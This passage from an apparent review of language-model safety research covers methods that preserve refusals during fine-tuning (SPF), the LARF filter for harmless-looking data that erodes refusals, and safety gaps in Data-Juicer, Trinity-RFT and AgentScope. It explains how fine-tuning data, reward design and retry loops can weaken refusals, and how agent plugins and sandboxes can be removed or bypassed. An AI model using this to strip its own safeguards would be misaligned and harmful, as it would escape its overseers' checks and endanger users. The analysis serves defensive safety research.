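instead of g. For example, if s = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 4), then g · s = −3 and the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The model still learns from the second number, which doesn't affect safety.

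Zhang and colleagues report that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, and that SPF maintains task performance while recovering nearly all of the original safety, even under adversarial fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and general learning share the same directions. The results may differ because SPF checks for conflict at every step and removes only movement that would weaken refusals, while the filters in the earlier study were applied to the finished change, regardless of whether a movement helped or harmed safety.

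### Removing the examples that weaken refusals

A developer can also change the data instead of the training method. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter, LARF, that combines this approach with the search for safety layers. The lead authors are Hao Li and Lijun Li of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Yaliang Li was not involved. LARF targets training data that looks harmless but weakens refusals. Ordinary toxicity filters miss this data because it contains nothing toxic.

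LARF begins with the scaling test from the Safety Layers paper, but scales one layer at a time, up and down by 10% and 20%, and selects the layer where the number of refusals changes most. This is layer 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3, layer 13 is either the last layer of the block reported in the Safety Layers paper or just past it, depending on whether layers are counted from zero. But the search started at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers don't encode safety information, so it couldn't have selected most of the layers in that block.

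The next step uses two small reference sets. Both contain the same harmful requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. LARF runs each example through the model, takes the hidden vector at the end of the answer from the selected layer, and averages the vectors in each set. It then scores every training example by

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

where r is the example's own vector and the other two are the averages. An example with cosines of 0.80 and 0.65 would score 0.15, and one with 0.70 and 0.72 would score −0.02 (these numbers are invented). The developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

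To check the scores, Hao Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on different selections of 1,000 examples from Alpaca. The original model answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on random examples it answered 18.5%, and after training on the highest-scoring examples it answered 39%. Training on the lowest-scoring examples lowered the rate to 0%. The scores can therefore be used to find data that affects refusals.

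Removing the worst examples from a realistic dataset had a smaller effect. The team took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, and removed either 2,000 at random or the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table shows the share of harmful requests that, after training, received answers graded as most harmful.

| Model and task | Random removal | LARF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, code | 28.00% | 22.00% |
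| Llama-3, medicine | 29.25% | 28.75% |
| Llama-3, mathematics | 18.75% | 18.00% |
| Llama-3.1, code | 14.50% | 10.25% |
| Llama-3.1, medicine | 11.00% | 10.25% |
| Llama-3.1, mathematics | 14.50% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5, code | 37.50% | 31.50% |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 25.75% | 20.50% |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 26.25% | 25.50% |

The average improvement is 2.7 percentage points, most of it from the code data. The filter hardly changed performance on the tasks, and it processed the Alpaca dataset in half an hour on one graphics processor. But most of the harmful answers remained, and the team says that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

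The high-scoring examples also have a recognisable style. Of the 1,000 that LARF ranked highest in Alpaca for Llama-3.1, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with 276 in a typical 1,000, and answers across the top 1,000 were about two and a half times as long as average. The team suggests that long, structured answers disrupt the model's habit of replying to harmful requests with a short refusal. If so, a filter that removed long lists might have some of the same effect without looking inside the model.

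Filtering and freezing could complement each other. In tests by Lee and colleagues, freezing worked when 5% of the data was harmful but mostly failed at 15%, so a filter that lowered the harmful share could bring a dataset into the range where freezing helps. Hao Li and colleagues likewise recommend combining their filter with a safer training method.

### Reasoning models

Yaliang Li's later work extends to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He is the last author, and Kang Zhou the first, of *IRD: Steering Reasoning Models with Intent, Risk, and Decision*, a 2026 paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP.

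The Safety Layers experiments compared hidden vectors only at the end of the prompt, so they did not cover a problem that reasoning models pose. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words between that point and its answer, and it can change course at any of them. Freezing layers might preserve its first reaction to a harmful request, but fine-tuning could still teach it to reason toward a harmful answer.

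## Data-Juicer, Trinity-RFT and AgentScope

Most developers fine-tune models with software that other people wrote, so a model's refusals depend partly on what that software does and checks. Li is a corresponding author of the papers on three such systems from Alibaba. Data-Juicer prepares training data, Trinity-RFT fine-tunes models through trial and reward, and AgentScope runs agents. Trinity-RFT processes its data with Data-Juicer's operators, and Data-Juicer 2.0 uses AgentScope agents to turn plain-language requests into data processing jobs.

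### Operators and recipes

Data-Juicer divides data preparation into operators, reusable steps that each do one job. *Data-Juicer* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), published at the database conference SIGMOD in 2024, describes more than 50 operators. Formatters load files into a common format, mappers edit text, filters drop samples that fail a test, and deduplicators remove copies. A data recipe is a configuration file that lists the operators in order, with their settings.

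Suppose a developer has collected a web page about baking bread and runs it through a five-step recipe (the page and the settings are invented):

1. A formatter turns the page into a record with separate places for the text, for background information such as the date, and for statistics.
2. A mapper deletes the copyright notice at the top, which leaves 400 words.
3. A filter counts the words and records the number. The minimum is 50, so the page stays.
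4. Another filter calculates the share of words that appear on a list of flagged words, such as slurs. One of the 400 words is on the list, which makes 0.25%. The limit is 1%, so the page stays.
5. A deduplicator finds the same text at another address and keeps only one copy.

The filters calculate a statistic first and apply the limit afterwards, so a developer can look at the figures for the whole dataset before choosing a limit. A limit of 0.2% would remove the bread page.

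Data-Juicer can also search for good settings automatically. In one example, the software adjusts how much to take from each of several datasets so as to maximise

n/N + s

where n is the number of tokens in the mixture, N is the number in all the datasets together, and s is the mixture's average quality score. A mixture that keeps 80% of the tokens at an average quality of 0.5 would score 1.3, and one that keeps half of them at 0.9 would score 1.4, so the search would prefer the smaller one (these numbers are invented). The quality score comes from a classifier that imitates the one OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3. Users can add other measures to the target, including toxicity, but the search improves only what they include.

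To test their recipes, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on refined versions of two public datasets, RedPajama and the Pile. They then continued its training on examples of instructions and answers, either unprocessed or processed with Data-Juicer. The scores are averages over 16 tasks from HELM, a collection of language model tests.

| Model | Training data | Tokens (billions) | Score |
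|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | The Pile | 300 | 33.96 |
| Falcon-1.3B | RefinedWeb | 350 | 33.97 |
| LLaMA-1.3B | Data-Juicer recipe | 150 | 34.21 |
| LLaMA-1.3B | The same, plus original instruction data | 150 + 15 | 35.04 |
| LLaMA-1.3B | The same, plus refined instruction data | 150 + 4.7 | 36.76 |

The first three models differ in more than their data, and their scores are within 0.25 points of each other. The last two rows are a better test of the recipe because both runs continue from the same model. The refined data gave a larger improvement with less than a third of the tokens.

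Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 40,000 conversations selected with Data-Juicer, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred the Data-Juicer model's answer 44 times and the Alpaca model's 16 times, and judged the other 100 pairs to be ties. Alpaca is the dataset that weakened Llama-2's refusals in the tests by Qi and colleagues, so it would have been useful to compare how often these two models refused harmful requests, but the main experiments don't do so. Chen and colleagues do acknowledge that it is an open question how to process fine-tuning data for the most usefulness and the least risk.

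### Larger datasets and small trial runs

The first Data-Juicer handled only text. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added about 100 operators, most for images, video and audio. It can also pause for people to label samples, and it can use language models to score a sample's quality or difficulty. In the largest test, it processed 70 billion samples in about two hours on 6,400 processor cores. The experiments measure speed and scale, and the paper leaves wider safety considerations, including data privacy, to future work.

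Training a large model on each candidate data recipe would cost too much, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Juicer Sandbox*, compare recipes in small trial runs. For each filter, they sort the data by the filter's statistic and split it into pools with low, middle and high values. They train a small model on each pool and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare the results. With N filters, this takes 3N + 1 runs. They then combine the most promising filters, test the combinations in the same way, and use the best recipe for the large run.

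If each trial costs a fraction r of a full run and there are m trials, the total cost in full runs is

1 + m × r

Testing ten filters individually takes 31 trials. If each trial uses 1% of the compute needed to train the large model, the trials and the final run together would use 1.31 times that compute.

In one test of the method, the team trained MGM-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The selected recipe left 159,000 distinct samples, each used four times in training. The model scored 2.12% higher on average across four benchmarks than one trained on the full set of 1,226,000 samples, and it needed about half the computing in this stage of training.

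The trials also tested a filter that matters for safety. It gives every image or video a "not safe for work" score, which estimates how likely the content is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The table compares models trained on each pool with the model trained on a random sample.

| Task | Lowest scores | Middle scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text from images | +7.13% | +18.44% | +66.38% |
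| Producing video from text | +0.82% | −0.05% | −0.57% |
| Matching images with text | +12.18% | +1.28% | −18.38% |

In the image-to-text trials, the pool with the highest unsafe scores gave the best results of any pool. Chen and colleagues suggest that such images are rare, which makes the pool more varied. These scores are high only relative to the rest of the dataset, so many of the images may be harmless. All three pools also beat the random sample, which is odd because the sample comes from the same data. Single small runs may be too noisy to rank the pools precisely. In later trials, adding this filter to others generally made the results worse, and a pair of text filters did better.

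Still, a developer who chose the recipe by benchmark scores alone would have followed the first trial and selected the images that a safety filter is meant to remove. The Sandbox could use the harmful rate as one of its measures and reject any recipe that raises it, but the main experiments don't include this.

### What a toxicity filter can miss

Several of Data-Juicer's operators are relevant to safety. Besides the flagged-word filter, there are filters for unsafe images and videos, and mappers that blur faces to protect people's privacy. Other new operators, by contrast, label the apparent age, gender and race of people in videos. The filters and face-blurring mappers can keep offensive or private material out of a dataset. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a model fine-tuned on the remaining data will still refuse harmful requests.

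A training sample might be a request for five ways to save money, answered with a numbered list. It contains no flagged words, so the filter scores it zero and no stricter limit would remove it. Yet its point-by-point style is typical of the samples that LARF ranks as most likely to weaken refusals. A toxicity filter measures only the text, but the effect on refusals also depends on how training on that text changes a particular model's weights.

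Such a filter can also remove samples that would help keep a model safe. For example, a strict filter may drop a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal, because the sample contains alarming words. Qi and colleagues found that mixing refusals into the training data preserves some safety. Data-Juicer lets a developer apply an operator to one part of a record, so the filter could check only the answers, but it would still drop refusals that repeat the alarming words.

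A filter like LARF would fit into Data-Juicer fairly easily, since Data-Juicer's filters already score samples and apply a limit, and users can add their own operators. But LARF's scores come from one model's hidden vectors, so a developer would have to recalculate them for each new model, whereas data filtered once for flagged words can be used to train any model.

### Trinity-RFT: training on rewards

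Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers from a dataset, while in reinforcement fine-tuning the model writes its own answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. *Trinity-RFT* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among an explorer, a buffer and a trainer.

The explorer gives a task to a copy of the model, collects several answers and computes a reward for each. It saves the answers and rewards in the buffer, which can also hold examples written by people. The trainer takes batches from the buffer, updates the model's weights and sends them to the explorer. Because the explorer and trainer connect only through the buffer and these weight updates, they can run on different machines and at different speeds. If a reward is delayed, the buffer holds the answer until it is ready for training.

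The paper's experiments use GRPO, a common training method that compares answers to the same task with one another. Its starting point is

r_i − mean(r)

where r_i is the reward for answer i and mean(r) is the average for the group. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

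Developers can process data at two points. Before training, Data-Juicer's operators can clean the tasks and sort them. In one experiment, a language model rated the difficulty of school mathematics problems, and starting with the easier ones led to steadier improvement. After the explorer collects answers, the operators can remove some of them, rewrite them or adjust their rewards.

Most of the measured results are for mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics tests from 35.10 to 41.54 in 130 hours. When the trainer used answers from a slightly older copy of the model, it didn't have to wait for the explorer, and the model reached 40.89 in 49 hours. Other examples use ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, which supplies the reward.

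Pan and colleagues also tried adding a quality score to the reward. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored each of a much smaller model's answers from −0.5 to 0.5. Accuracy improved, but the answers also became slightly longer, which the team thinks reflects the larger model's preferences. Such a score rewards whatever the grader favors, including its mistakes and habits. A score with this range can also cancel the reward for being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 before the quality score is added, a correct answer with the lowest score and a wrong answer with the highest both end up with 0.5, so training would not favor the correct one.

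Trinity-RFT can check tasks for toxicity and ethical problems, and developers can add safety scores to the reward. The experiments don't test either feature. They reward correct answers, completed tasks, quality and variety. A safety score is also useful only if the tasks lead to answers that differ in safety. If the tasks are all mathematics problems, every answer will probably get nearly the same safety score, and the comparison within each group will cancel it out.

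In the main mathematics runs, Pan and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty to encourage the model to try different answers. This penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. It isn't designed to preserve refusals, but removing it leaves one fewer restraint on how the model changes. Testing the model on harmful requests before and after these runs would show whether it became less likely to refuse them.

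### AgentScope: faults and harmful tasks

An agent built on a language model can fail in many ways unrelated to harm. *AgentScope* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts these failures by what it takes to fix them.

| Kind of error | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | A model service is too busy to reply | Try again |
| Rule-resolvable | A reply lacks a closing bracket | Add the bracket by a fixed rule |
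| Model-resolvable | A reply has the right format but a wrong value | Ask the model again, or have an agent or a person criticise the reply |
| Unresolvable | An access key has expired | Record the problem for the developer |

The order reduces calls to the model, since a fixed rule can repair a bracket without one. It also matters in systems with several agents, where one agent's faulty output becomes another's input.

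This kind of robustness is different from safety. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a fraudulent email to a thousand people. If the model agrees and produces a correctly formatted instruction for the mail tool, none of the four kinds of error has occurred. If the mail service is briefly unavailable, the retry mechanism helps the agent send the email.

AgentScope's fault tolerance could weaken a model's refusals. A developer can specify a function that parses the model's reply and how many attempts the model gets if parsing fails. A function that expects structured data would fail to parse a refusal in plain English, and the software might then ask again. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, three attempts would give a 14% chance of at least one harmful reply. In practice, the attempts may not be independent. AgentScope has no separate error category for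 refusals, so it is up to the developer to make the function recognise them.

The next version, described in *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives developers and users more control. A user can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task, and the agent keeps a record of what it has done. Developers can attach hooks, pieces of code that run before or after each step and can check or change what passes through. They can also divide tools into groups and switch groups on and off. The groups are meant to spare the agent from choosing among too many tools, rather than to serve as a safety control. The agent can switch groups back on by itself, so a developer who wants to keep a tool from it has to leave that tool out altogether.

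AgentScope 1.0 also includes a sandbox, a closed environment for running tools. AgentScope's current *sandbox and tool* documentation describes separate sandboxes for browsers, file systems and other uses, which control side effects. If an agent deletes the wrong files inside a file-system sandbox, the damage should stay there. The sandbox isolates the tool's actions but doesn't change the model's decisions, so an agent with a sandboxed browser might still submit a fraudulent form to a real website. The protection also depends on setup, because developers can connect tools without a sandbox.

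Both AgentScope papers explain the design and give example applications. Neither is designed to measure whether agents refuse harmful tasks, though version 1.0 includes an evaluation module that developers could use to test this.

### Newer safeguards for agents

Alibaba now offers content screening as a separate service, so an agent built with AgentScope alone doesn't have it. Alibaba Cloud's *AgentScope integration guide* describes a plugin for versions 1.0 and 2.0 that screens user input, model output and tool calls. In version 1.0, the plugin uses AgentScope's hooks to run one check before the agent replies and another on the text as it appears. The Chinese edition, *AgentScope集成AI安全护栏指南*, shows that developers can add the plugin without changing the agent's code, but they need an Alibaba Cloud key.

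The plugin could catch some requests that a fine-tuned model no longer refuses, because it works outside the model and fine-tuning can't change it. This makes it a useful addition to methods such as SPPFT, which try to preserve the model's refusals. But the plugin can make mistakes, and anyone who controls the agent's code can remove it.

QwenPaw, a personal assistant from the AgentScope project, has more safeguards built in. It can run on a user's own computer and work with documents and messaging services, so a bad command could do serious damage. QwenPaw's package page lists a tool guard, control over which files the assistant can open, and a security scan of skills, the add-ons that extend what it can do. A copy of QwenPaw's description in a package under another name also lists an access policy, a kernel-level sandbox, and the blocking of dangerous commands before they run.

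These features address a different risk from the one in the Safety Layers paper. A file guard can stop an assistant from reading private documents even if the model no longer refuses any request. But it wouldn't stop that model from writing a convincing fraudulent letter, because doing so requires no forbidden file or dangerous command.
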